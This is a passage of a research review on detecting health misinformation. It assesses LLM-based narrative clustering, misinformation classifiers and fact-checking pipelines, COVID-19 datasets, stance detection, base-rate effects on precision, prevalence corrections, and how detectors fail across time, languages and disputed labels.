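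Some of the work continues in regional reports. WHO African Region's *AIRA Infodemic Insights Report, 1 January–28 February 2026* (2026) covers mpox in Madagascar, a persistent rumour in Congo about the theft of men's genitals, and unanswered questions about lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug. A two-month report like this can explain a rumour's local context but can't provide the daily figures that EARS did.

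Agencies that want those figures need their own tools or commercial ones, and many analysts were dissatisfied with theirs even while EARS was running. In White and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 39% of those who answered said their platform fully met their needs. Only 32% looked at both the size and the growth rate of narratives, and another 36% wanted to but didn't know how.

### Letting software find the narratives

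EARS could only count topics that someone had put on its list. Newer systems group posts by meaning and then have an LLM describe each group. *MMMMM* (2026), a study of misinformation in several languages and media, uses a typical method. A program converts each post into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then divides the posts on each broad topic into clusters of about 50. An LLM summarises the 20 posts closest to the centre of each cluster in a short sentence. The researchers read the summaries and pick out the narratives that interest them.

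Clustering can group posts that share no important words, but it may also group posts that deny a claim with posts that make it.

LLMs can also make older methods easier to use. A *topic model* finds sets of words that tend to occur together, but someone then has to work out what each set is about. For *Twitter reveals spatio-temporal variation in vaccine concerns in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT the top ten words of each of 200 topics and asked for a short phrase describing each, and one of them checked the results. *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models* also gives the LLM the five posts closest to the centre of each topic. In its example, the words include "masks", "oxygen" and "hypoxia", which suggest the claim that masks deprive people of oxygen, but several of the posts are about health agencies contradicting themselves on masks. An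 LLM given only the words might therefore name a different narrative from one also given the posts.

Hutchinson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, tested ChatGPT-4 on Australian news reports and tweets about COVID-19 measures. ChatGPT-4's topics were closer than a traditional topic model's to those a person had found. The researchers rated 13 of its 20 thematic summaries proficient and the other seven partially proficient, and found them coherent but lacking in context. ChatGPT-4 and four other tools agreed poorly with people about whether a text was positive, negative or neutral towards a measure such as masks or vaccination. This is a serious weakness for an agency that wants to separate people who make a claim from those who reject it. However, the researchers used ChatGPT-4 in March 2024, and current models are much more capable.

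An LLM can also clean up posts before they are grouped. Xin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Public Response Topics*, had LLMs rewrite 25,027 replies to tweets from the CDC. This raised a standard measure of how well the words in each topic fit together from 0.41 to 0.47 with BERTopic, which clusters embeddings, and from 0.31 to 0.50 with an older topic model. But that measure doesn't track whether the rewriting changed a reply's meaning. Four experts compared 30 of the original replies with their rewrites and rated the rewrites 3.9 out of 5 on average for preserving meaning, stance and tone. Converting slang into formal English scored worse than lighter editing, so the version that is easiest to sort may not preserve what the person meant.

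The most direct test of this approach is *From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an LLM to extract claims from texts, grouped the claims, and had the LLM name the narratives. They compared two ways of grouping the claims, clustering and a network that links related claims and looks for closely connected communities. Two of the researchers judged the names and accepted between 47% and 62% as recognisable disinformation narratives, depending on the method and the texts. Clustering did better on both sets of texts. The texts in this test were climate advertisements and news articles, so the figures may not carry over to health rumours.

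The news articles were mainly about the war in Ukraine and climate change. With its usual settings, one clustering method produced 141 narratives, but only 2% were about climate because it discarded groups of fewer than 25 claims as noise, and most of the climate groups were smaller than that. Reducing the minimum to 15 raised the climate share to 34% and the total to 332 narratives. A minimum of two produced 4,069 narratives, more than anyone would want to check. The network method kept both topics at every setting.

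Clustering also drops claims that appear only once. In the network method, 30% of the narratives from the advertisements and 38% of those from the news articles came from a single claim, and the annotators recognised many of them as disinformation. Losing these matters to an agency trying to catch a rumour early, since every rumour starts with a few posts. But it is hard to decide which of them deserve attention. The annotators often disagreed about unfamiliar narratives. Of the 31 narratives that at least one annotator placed outside the subjects of the news collection, they agreed on only nine. The two LLMs that Upravitelev and colleagues tried as judges could not replace the annotators, because they agreed more with each other than with the people.

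Because EARS's categories were fixed, an analyst could compare them from week to week. A cluster found this week may have no exact counterpart in last week's posts, so its growth is hard to measure. An agency could combine the two approaches by using clustering to discover a narrative, describing it in a sentence, and having an LLM check posts from the current week and the previous four against that description. The resulting weekly counts would work in the EARS formula.

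## Deciding whether a claim is false

An agency can know that posts linking a vaccine to infertility have doubled without knowing whether any of them are false. Programs that check whether posts are false use one of two designs. A misinformation classifier is trained on posts that people have labelled true or false, and classifies new posts by their wording. A fact-checking chain searches for evidence about a post's claims. Much of the early COVID-19 research used classifiers. LLMs have since made fact-checking chains far easier to build.

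### Judging a post by its wording

Patel, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability*, describe the usual calculation. A language model converts the post into a list of numbers, much like the embeddings used for clustering. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results to get a score, z. A formula then converts z into a value between 0 and 1:

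σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

A post with a z of 1.5 gets a value of 0.82. The usual threshold is 0.5, so the program labels the post fake. A post with a z of −1 gets 0.27 and is labeled real.

The 0.82 reflects how closely the post resembles posts that people labelled false, not the probability that the claim is false. Typical cues are capital letters, exclamation marks and emotional language, according to Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* (2026). "The vaccine has killed 12 people" and "The vaccine has killed 1,200 people" will probably get almost the same value, because the program doesn't look up the number of deaths.

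Classifiers are fast, though. The smaller of Patel and colleagues' two models processed about 72 texts a second. At that rate, it would need a little over six hours to process the 1.6 million items that WHO's contractor reviewed each week.

### The COVID-19 datasets

Cui and Lee (2020) assembled *CoAID*, one of the early collections of true and false articles. They took the true articles from nine sources they considered reliable, including WHO and the Mayo Clinic, and found the false ones through fact-checking websites. The first version had 1,568 true articles and 135 false ones. Cui and Lee trained nine methods on three-quarters of the articles and tested them on the rest, which would have included only about 34 false articles. The best method, which also used readers' comments, had a precision of 90%, an F1 score of 58% and a recall of 48%, meaning it missed about half of the false articles.

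Newer language models soon did much better, and *Mega-COV* (2020) reports scores in the mid to high 90s on a later version of CoAID's news articles. But a program may be able to distinguish a Mayo Clinic article from a hoax by style alone. Labels can also go out of date. One of the most common claims in CoAID was "COVID-19 is airborne", which WHO denied in March 2020 and later accepted.

The best-known scores come from CONSTRAINT 2021, a competition to sort English posts about COVID-19 into "real" and "fake". The organisers supplied 10,700 posts, 5,600 real and 5,100 fake (*Constraint 2021*, 2021). One fake post claimed that taking Crocin, a brand of paracetamol, three times a day keeps people safe. *g2tmn at Constraint@AAAI2021* (Glazkova, Glazkov and Trifonov, 2020) describes the winning entry among 166 teams. It reached an F1 score of 98.7%, which corresponds to about 28 mistakes in the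 2,140 test posts.

Their system took a majority vote among three copies of COVID-Twitter-BERT, a version of BERT that Müller, Salathé and Kummervold (2020) had trained further on 22.5 million tweets about the coronavirus. This training teaches the model to fill in hidden words, so it learns a subject's vocabulary but not which statements are true. Müller and colleagues found that it raised the average F1 score on five classification tasks from 80.2% to 83.3%, but none of those tasks involved judging whether a tweet was true. On posts the CONSTRAINT organisers set aside for checking progress, COVID-Twitter-BERT scored 98.1% and ordinary BERT 96.8%.

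The CONSTRAINT posts were probably easy to sort. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 93% on them in *Checkovid* (2021). Many "real" posts read like official announcements, such as death counts and testing totals. Glazkova and colleagues noticed that mentioning a major news channel such as CNN tended to mark a post as real. Their system often misclassified false reports of case numbers, which can be worded exactly like true ones, and it sometimes flagged true posts about vaccines or politics as false.

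Some of the labels are also doubtful. One example labeled "fake" is the headline "Obama Calls Trump's Coronavirus Response A Chaotic Disaster", although news outlets reported in May 2020 that Obama had said almost exactly that.

Researchers still use this dataset. *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models* reports 98% accuracy for a BERT classifier trained partly on it, but includes no test on live social media. Such classifiers tend to score lower on new claims. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies Against Health Misinformation* (Cianciulli, Santoro and colleagues, 2025), a review of 63 studies, concludes that getting such models to work in public health practice remains a central challenge.

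### One claim through the fact-checking chain

In April 2024 a video alleged that an outbreak of haemorrhagic fever had killed a student at a hospital in Lokoja, in Nigeria's Kogi State. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (Bukar, Abduljalil and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show why a fact-checker needs local evidence as well as general medical knowledge. For example, a program that found the video with the caption "Lassa is here, a student has died, stay safe!" would need both to check the claim.

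The program first looks for statements that evidence could settle. It finds three: a student died at the hospital, the cause was Lassa fever, and there is an outbreak in Kogi. It leaves out "Stay safe" because that is advice. Separating the statements is useful because some may be true and others false.

The program then compares each statement with a database of claims that fact-checkers have already judged. In the first few hours, no entry would match. The closest might be a Lassa rumour from another state or an earlier year, which the program would have to reject even if the wording were nearly identical.

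Next, the program searches trusted documents. A WHO fact sheet would confirm that Lassa is a haemorrhagic fever found in Nigeria, which makes the story plausible. The Nigeria Centre for Disease Control and Prevention publishes reports of cases and deaths by state, but last week's report can't rule out a death yesterday. In the real case, the state's health commissioner provided the decisive evidence by announcing that the patient had tested negative for Lassa and that there was no outbreak.

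The last step is to reach a verdict. The right verdict on the outbreak claim was "not enough evidence" before the announcement and "false" afterwards. The negative test is also evidence against Lassa as the cause, but it does not show that nobody died.

Few rumours are this new. Fact-checkers have rejected the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility many times, so for most posts that repeat it, the program only needs to match the post to the claim already checked. Hossain, Logan and colleagues tested this kind of matching in *COVIDLIES*, using tweets from March and April 2020 and a list of 86 misconceptions from Wikipedia. The best method, which used COVID-Twitter-BERT, ranked the right misconception first 61% of the time and in the top ten 96% of the time. With ordinary BERT, the figures were 42% and 85%. A fact-checker who saw the best method's top ten suggestions would therefore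 nearly always find the right one, but a program that accepted the first suggestion would often be wrong.

### Stance detection

A post can match a claim that its author doesn't believe. "The jab made me infertile" and "Sure, the jab makes you infertile, ask my three toddlers" both match the infertility claim, but only the first spreads it. *Stance detection* sorts posts by their attitude towards a claim, usually into "agree", "disagree" and "no stance".

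For each misconception, Hossain and colleagues selected the most similar tweets, and researchers at a medical school labelled each tweet's stance on it. Of the 6,761 tweet-misconception pairs, 10% were labelled "agree", 5% "disagree" and 85% "no stance", which included irrelevant tweets. Even the researchers often disagreed. When four of them labelled the same 200 pairs, their agreement was 79%. One tweet joked about people stocking up on water to survive the coronavirus while living on Diet Coke and cheeseburgers. One researcher thought it endorsed the claim that drinking water protects against the virus, but the group eventually settled on "no stance".

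There were too few labelled tweets to train a program on, so Hossain and colleagues borrowed programs trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best combination gave these results:

| Stance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 63.3% | 30.6% | 41.2% |
| Disagree | 14.4% | 34.1% | 20.3% |
| No stance | 90.0% | 88.0% | 89.0% |

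The program missed about seven in ten of the tweets that spread a myth. About six in seven of the tweets it labelled "disagree" did not reject the myth, so an agency could not have used the program to find allies already correcting a rumour.

*Automatic Detection of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation with Graph Link Prediction* (2021) added 7,246 labelled tweets, judged against 17 false or misleading claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Hou, van der Putten and Verberne (2022) added another 2,631 in *The COVMis-Stance dataset* and found that a program did best when they trained it first on general sentence pairs and then on older collections of rumours and COVID-19 misconceptions.

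With an LLM, an analyst can instead write the distinction into the instructions. Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) did this in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, a study of breast cancer videos on TikTok. They told the model to flag content that presented, promoted or endorsed a harmful false claim, but not content that merely mentioned, questioned or corrected one. Personal stories counted only if they promoted such a claim or encouraged people to avoid standard care.

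### LLMs with and without evidence

An LLM given only a claim has to judge it from what it learned in training. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) also gives the model documents relevant to the claim. *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 alone with GPT-4 connected to the abstracts of 126,984 peer-reviewed papers.

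In the simplest version, a program finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the claim's, and GPT-4 gives a verdict and cites a paper. In a more complex version, GPT-4 also grades each passage for relevance. If the passages are irrelevant, it rewrites the claim and searches again. It then checks that its answer addresses the claim and that the passages support the answer, and repeats the process if either check fails.

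Li and colleagues used two sets of 500 claims, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each set. One set came from social media and news outlets, and GPT-4 wrote the other from the papers. The table gives the accuracy of each version.

| Version | Claims from media | Claims written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 85.6% | 96.0% |
| Simple retrieval | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval with grading and rewriting | 97.3% | 97.8% |

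On the claims from media, retrieval with grading and rewriting cut mistakes from 72 to about 14, and simple retrieval accounts for most of the improvement. But many of the claims were easy to judge, such as "Chewing raw onions can prevent COVID-19". The papers run to January 2024, by which time researchers had settled many of the questions that mattered in 2020. No comparable collection exists in the first weeks of an outbreak caused by a new virus.

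The extra checks may also miss some errors. In one published example, a version with grading was given a claim about pangolins, but the printed answer rates a claim about a new wave of infections as true. This may just be an error in the table.

Models scored much lower on a harder test. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 LLMs more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Without outside information, standard models had F1 scores of roughly 10% to 30%, and models designed to reason at length did little better. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts are online. When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best model reached 90%.

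However, the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so a model that received the right summary could copy the answer. This is good evidence for matching claims to existing fact-checks, but weak evidence that LLMs can weigh evidence themselves. The low scores should also be read cautiously, because a model that answers "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" counts as wrong, although an agency deciding whether to respond to a rumour would seldom care about the difference.

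Retrieval also needs a collection that covers the claims. Bukar and colleagues tested small language models on 67 claims about outbreaks in Nigeria, which they labelled true, false or misleading. One claim blamed tiger-nut drinks for the 2024 cholera outbreak in Lagos, but the suspected link was contaminated water used to make them. BERT without retrieval was the most accurate, at 71%. Adding texts from WHO and the Nigerian agency did not help, which Bukar and colleagues attribute to the small size and limited coverage of their collection. With only 67 claims, a few different answers could have changed the result.

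### Video and images

Some earlier programs analysed text and images together. Cianciulli and colleagues cite one that recognised anti-vaccine content on Instagram with more than 97% accuracy. But a post can oppose vaccination without making a false claim, so this task is closer to stance detection than to fact-checking.

Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *RELIANCE*. They searched TikTok for 56 questions about pregnancy and the period after birth and collected the top six videos for each, 336 in all. An LLM transcribed the speech and on-screen text and described the visuals. Clinicians picked out 409 health claims and labelled each for accuracy and potential harm. Balloli and colleagues asked four LLMs either to judge a single claim or to decide whether a whole video contained anything inaccurate.

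The models did about 15% worse on whole videos than on single claims. A model judging a whole video has to find the doubtful claim among greetings, anecdotes and sound advice before assessing it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 84.2% accurate on whole videos. A program that approved every video would have scored about 59%, because that share of the videos was accurate. The clinicians agreed with one another on accuracy about 83% of the time, which suggests that some of the answers counted as model errors were on videos where experts differ.

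Qwen models, a family of openly available LLMs, performed similarly at sizes from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). These are all small by current standards, so the largest models might still do better.

Jamie and colleagues gave their model, GPT-5.4-nano, much less information. It received one screenshot from the middle of each video, with the comments hidden, so it could miss anything said aloud. They validated its output against human labels.

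The model flagged possible misinformation in 54% of the relevant results when the search used the language of alternative medicine, such as "breast swelling herbal remedies", and in 6% to 7% when it used medical language. If the model wrongly flagged even 3% of harmless videos, false alarms would make up a large part of the lower figure, but they could not explain the gap between the two.

### What current models change

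The strongest LLMs of late 2026 are much more capable than the models in these studies. A single model can now interpret images, search for documents and carry out every step of the chain.

Newer models also answer vaccine questions more accurately. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* tested 13 LLMs on 1,886 multiple-choice questions, and the odds of a correct answer were 57% higher for newer flagship models than for earlier ones. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four chatbots on 90 questions in March 2026, and the share of correct answers ranged from 86% for ChatGPT to 98% for Gemini.

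A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, whereas a post may draw a misleading conclusion from a true statistic. General knowledge could not have shown whether the Lokoja rumour was true, because that depended on one patient's test result.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. It is therefore unclear how much worse those models are at judging whole videos than single claims, how well they recognise sarcasm in languages such as Hausa or Lingala, and how reliably they would answer "not enough evidence" when a rumour is a few hours old. A good test would give a model only the documents available on the day each rumour appeared, and compare its verdicts with those that fact-checkers could have justified that day.

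## How often the detectors are wrong

A detector can score well in tests and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because false claims usually make up a small share of what people write. Suppose 2% of 100,000 posts are false, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It catches 1,800 of the 2,000 false posts, but it also flags 5% of the 98,000 harmless ones, or 4,900. Only 27% of its flags are right. The same detector does much better where false posts are common:

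| Share of posts that are false | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
| 48% | 43,200 | 2,600 | 94% |

The last row has about the same mix as the CONSTRAINT competition, so high precision there says little about an ordinary feed. Epidemiologists know the problem from screening for rare diseases. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula, which in this report's terms is:

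precision = recall × share false ÷ (recall × share false + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share false))

The 2% figure is realistic. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh (2023), in *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, sampled 5,000 comments posted on four US news networks' YouTube channels between December 2019 and November 2020. Of the 4,987 they could judge, 83 (1.7%) contained COVID-19 misinformation. The comments covered every subject in the news, so the share among comments about COVID-19 must have been higher.

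If 2% of posts contain false claims, a detector would need a specificity of about 99.5% for 80% of its flags to be right. An agency can also improve precision by narrowing the search to one topic, such as vaccine side effects, where false claims are more common. But the harmless posts that remain will look more like the false ones, so specificity may fall.

### Estimating the true share

Sometimes an agency only needs to know how common false claims are, not which posts contain them. In the first example the detector flags 6.7% of posts, more than three times the true share. The *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests, can recover the right figure. The flags consist of false posts that the detector catches and harmless posts that it gets wrong:

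flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* rearranges this to find the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

= (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 2%

The simpler correction from the infertility example (flags × precision ÷ recall) also gives 2%, but it is accurate only while the true share of false posts stays the same. If that share doubles to 4%, the detector flags 8,400 posts. The simpler method, using the old precision of 27%, then gives 2.5%, while Rogan-Gladen gives 4%.

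The correction gives a negative estimate when the flagged share is lower than the false alarm rate. If the detector flags 4% of posts, the estimate is −1.2%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize the method because this happens often and because it treats a test's accuracy as known exactly. When false claims are rare, a small error in specificity can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the detector flags 6.7% of posts and the agency measured its 95% specificity on 500 harmless posts, which leaves a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the specificity is actually 97%, the true share is 4.3%. If it is 93%, the estimate falls below zero. Checking 7,300 harmless posts instead would narrow the range of estimates to between 1.4% and 2.6%.

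If a detector flags false and harmless posts at the same rate, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. Weak detectors come close to this, and according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate then becomes unstable. The paper also discusses an alternative that starts with the share of false posts people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it for the difference between the detector's flag rates in the full collection and in the sample.

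Researchers now correct LLMs' judgments in the same way, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The researchers measured its accuracy on 164 labelled pairs and had to assume it was the same across all 65,704 pairs, an assumption that is doubtful for misinformation.

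### Tests on other datasets

Yoo and KhudaBukhsh found an easy way to measure false alarms. Nobody could spread misinformation about COVID-19 before the disease existed, so almost any earlier comment that a detector flags is a false alarm. They trained BERT on each of four COVID-19 datasets and ran the resulting models on a million YouTube comments from before 12 December 2019.

| Training dataset | Share labelled misinformation | F1 on its own test posts | Share of pre-COVID comments flagged |
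|---|---|---|---|
| Infodemic | 30% | 78.7% | 1.7% |
| MisCov19 | 18% | 69.4% | 7.6% |
| Rumor | 66% | 89.9% | 18.3% |
| CoAID | 74% | 91.2% | 62.2% |

The two detectors with the best scores on their own data raised the most false alarms. Both were trained on datasets in which most items were false, which probably made them flag too many comments. The one trained on CoAID flagged 60.5% of comments from after the outbreak began and a slightly higher share of comments from before it. Small datasets also contain few examples of ordinary conversation. If "hoax" appears in the training data only in false posts about the virus, a detector may flag "this impeachment is a hoax".

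Suprem and Pu (2022), in *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, trained a separate version of COVID-Twitter-BERT on each of nine datasets and tested every version on all nine. The version trained on CoAID had an F1 score of 0.97 on CoAID and between 0.47 and 0.79 on the other eight. The 0.47 was on a set of headlines where even the version trained on those headlines scored 0.55, so not all of the drop is a failure to transfer.

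In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of general news in which all the real articles come from Reuters and the fake ones come from other outlets. Classifiers routinely score about 99% on it. A program given only each article's subject label scored 100%, because the real and fake articles shared no labels. When Verma trained a simple classifier on some subjects and tested it on others, its F1 score fell from 99% to 81%. Most of the drop came from a change in the proportion of fake articles. With the original proportion, the score was 94%. DistilBERT, a more capable language model, scored higher than the simple classifier on familiar subjects but only 69% on new ones, even with the original proportion of fake articles.

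Verma then tried the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims. They rated a false claim as more likely to be false than a true one 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was a hard test, because short claims look very different from news articles. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) reports a similar result for detectors that did well on a vaccine dataset. They lost up to 39.8% of their performance on claims that required factual knowledge, and did little better than guessing.

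### Later months and new diseases

An ordinary test puts some posts about a rumour in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector is tested only on rumours it has already seen. In *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation* (2021), scores fell significantly when researchers held back all the tweets about a claim until the test. Training data can also become outdated. In *Classifying COVID-19 vaccine narratives* (2022), most of the posts about vaccine development dated from 2020 and discussed Russia's announcement that it had registered the first COVID-19 vaccine. The classifier also did poorly on conspiracy theories, because new ones kept appearing.

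Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*, trained several classifiers on the first three months of a 25-month collection of tweets. Accuracy fell towards chance as the pandemic went on, though more slowly for classifiers that also used likes and shares. However, other programs, trained on existing COVID-19 datasets, had labelled most of the tweets. Such programs perform badly on new data, so some of the apparent decline may be due to labelling mistakes.

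*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) found that detectors' performance declined less on news articles. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification, the score fell from 0.46 to 0.33 when a detector was tested on unseen years, and from 0.48 to 0.37 on unseen publishers. It did not fall when COVID-19 was treated as an unseen event. That result offers limited reassurance, because each article was labelled by its publisher's reputation. Established publishers seem to have written about the pandemic much as they wrote about everything else, so a detector could still recognise them, which it could not do with an anonymous post about a new virus.

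There are few good tests of detectors on new diseases. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation*, found mpox misinformation harder to detect than COVID-19 misinformation. But they trained a separate detector for each dataset, so the result doesn't show how a detector trained on COVID-19 posts would have performed in the first week of an mpox outbreak.

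LLMs draw on broader knowledge than detectors trained on one small dataset, but some stories may still be newer than their training data. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 596 Chinese news items from early 2025, after its training had ended. GPT-4o classified 74.5% of them correctly, and a system in which LLMs debated each item before reaching a verdict classified 83.9% correctly. Labelling every item real would have scored 57%. Verhoeven and colleagues found that two reasoning LLMs outperformed the researchers' own detector on a smaller sample, though the LLMs often recognised the people and publishers in the articles. Current models are much stronger than those tested in these studies.

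### Languages, dialects and communities

Errors also vary between languages. EARS sorted Spanish posts less accurately than English ones, and most research on detectors covers only English. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (Farid, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 43 papers on detecting health misinformation, of which 72% were limited to English and two looked at detection across languages.

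Farid and colleagues machine-translated transcripts of 286 English-language videos about mental health into Bangla and had two native speakers correct the translations. They then compared the output of several small language models with an expert's annotations.

| Model | English recall | Bangla recall | English F1 | Bangla F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 31.3% | 52.7% | 42.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.3% | 41.2% | 56.0% | 55.7% |
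| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.1% | 15.2% | 34.0% | 23.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 13.4% | 11.1% | 19.9% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11.7% | 9.2% | 18.7% | 14.9% |

Three of the models did worse in Bangla, and Llama's F1 score fell by almost a third. Qwen3-8B did equally well in both languages. Phi-4 did far better in Bangla, which is hard to explain and is a reason for caution about the whole comparison. Farid and colleagues describe the task sometimes as extracting health claims and sometimes as detecting misinformation, so it isn't clear what the scores measure. Testing on translated English videos also can't establish how well a model handles the way people in Bangladesh talk about mental illness. The low recall is still worrying, since even Phi-4 missed nearly half of what the expert had marked in Bangla.

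Detectors can work well in languages other than English. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes a collection of 16,000 COVID-19 tweets in English, Arabic, Bulgarian and Dutch. A multilingual model reached F1 scores of 84% to 96% in the last three. Similar subject matter may help detectors transfer between languages more than similar grammar does. Farid and colleagues cite work in which detectors transferred well between Arabic and Chinese, where both sets of posts were about COVID-19, but poorly between English and Polish, where the contexts differed.

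There is less evidence on dialects. Farid and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-4 had difficulty with variation among Arabic dialects. A detector trained on little text in a dialect may miss rumours in it. If most of the dialect posts in its training data were false, it may instead treat the dialect itself as a sign that a post is false.

A detector's error rate can also vary with a publisher's politics. Verhoeven and colleagues estimated that their detector would correctly classify 93% of articles from a typical reliable centrist publisher, 86% from a left-leaning one and 79% from a right-leaning one. It would therefore wrongly flag articles from the right-leaning publisher about three times as often as articles from the centrist one.

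A platform that hides flagged posts penalizes people for belonging to a group if the detector's specificity is lower for that group. Suppose two communities post false claims equally often, but specificity is 95% for one and 85% for the other. The platform would hide 5% of the first community's harmless posts and 15% of the second's.

Low recall may also lead a health agency to overlook a community's rumours. Suppose 2% of a community's posts are false and the detector's specificity is 95%, but its recall in the community's language is only 40%. It would flag 5.7% of the posts. An analyst who applied the Rogan-Gladen correction using the detector's 90% recall in English would estimate that 0.8% of the posts are false, and might decide that the community needs no help. Analysts could not detect either problem from a single accuracy figure for all users.

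### Labels that people dispute

All of these error rates depend on people having labelled the posts correctly. Labelling mistakes also matter more when false posts are rare. If labellers recognise all 2,000 false posts in the first example but wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as false, they mislabel 980 posts, and about a third of the posts they call false are harmless.

Researchers often deal with disagreement over labels by dropping the disputed posts. Suprem and colleagues asked five people to label each tweet in a small part of their collection and kept only the tweets on which all five agreed. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh dropped 13 comments that they could not determine to be true or false. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than daily use, where a detector can't skip such posts. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance* describes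 a study in which crowd workers and four LLMs identified the author's stance in each of 1,000 tweets about vaccination. All of them did worse on tweets where experts only partly agreed.

Some stories mislead without saying anything false. In January 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a headline saying that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the CDC was investigating. Both statements were true, and a fact-checking program would have confirmed them. Many readers would have concluded that the vaccine killed him, though nobody had established that. A true-or-false label therefore can't show why an agency might want to respond to the story.

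Satire says false things without meaning to deceive. Some datasets count it as misinformation and others exclude it, according to Verhoeven and colleagues. They counted satirical publishers as unreliable, and their detector was expected to catch only 7% of articles from left-leaning ones and 14% from right-leaning ones. Whether those rates are a problem depends on the detector's purpose. A platform may be willing to leave satire alone, but satire can mislead people when someone copies it without naming the site it came from.

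### When official advice changed

Some claims were labelled according to official advice that later changed. Early in 2020 health agencies told healthy people not to wear masks, partly to save supplies for medical staff. On 29 February the US surgeon general wrote that masks did not effectively prevent the general public from catching the virus. The CDC began recommending cloth face coverings on 3 April, after evidence that people without symptoms could spread the disease. On 5 June WHO advised masks where the virus was widespread and people could not keep their distance. A post saying "healthy people don't need masks" therefore matched official advice in March but contradicted it by summer.

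The reversal on airborne transmission was slower. WHO declared on 28 March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne. In July, 239 scientists published an appeal for health authorities to recognise the risk, and WHO acknowledged that evidence was emerging. In spring 2021, WHO stated plainly in its public guidance that people could catch the virus by inhaling small particles that hang in the air. A detector trained on labels from March 2020 would flag posts that turned out to be right, and a test using labels from the same month would count those flags as correct.

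Facebook enforced a label on a claim about the origin of COVID-19 before the evidence was settled. In February 2021 it added the claim that the virus was man-made to its list of banned claims. On 26 May it announced that it would no longer remove such posts, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin and consultations with health experts. It had not decided that the claim was true. The same day, President Biden gave US intelligence agencies 90 days to look into the question again.

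"Man-made" also covers several different claims: that a government built a weapon, that scientists altered a virus, or that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory. In their August 2021 report, the intelligence agencies rejected the weapon theory. Most thought, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered the virus, and they disagreed about whether it had escaped from a laboratory. A program that matches posts by similarity could easily have treated all three claims as one. A detector trained on posts that Facebook removed in spring 2021 would also have kept flagging similar posts after the policy changed, until someone retrained it.

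### Remedies and their costs

The remedy that takes the least work is to train detectors on more harmless posts. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh took a detector trained on five combined datasets, found the pre-COVID comments it rated most likely to be misinformation, and added 1,000 of them to its training data as harmless examples, in two rounds. This cut the share of pre-COVID comments it flagged from 14.3% to 0.2% without any manual labelling. But two of a sample of 200 added comments repeated misinformation about earlier diseases. One claimed that Bill Gates used flu vaccines for population control, a rumour that returned with COVID-19. Too many such examples could train a detector to miss old rumours when they reappear.

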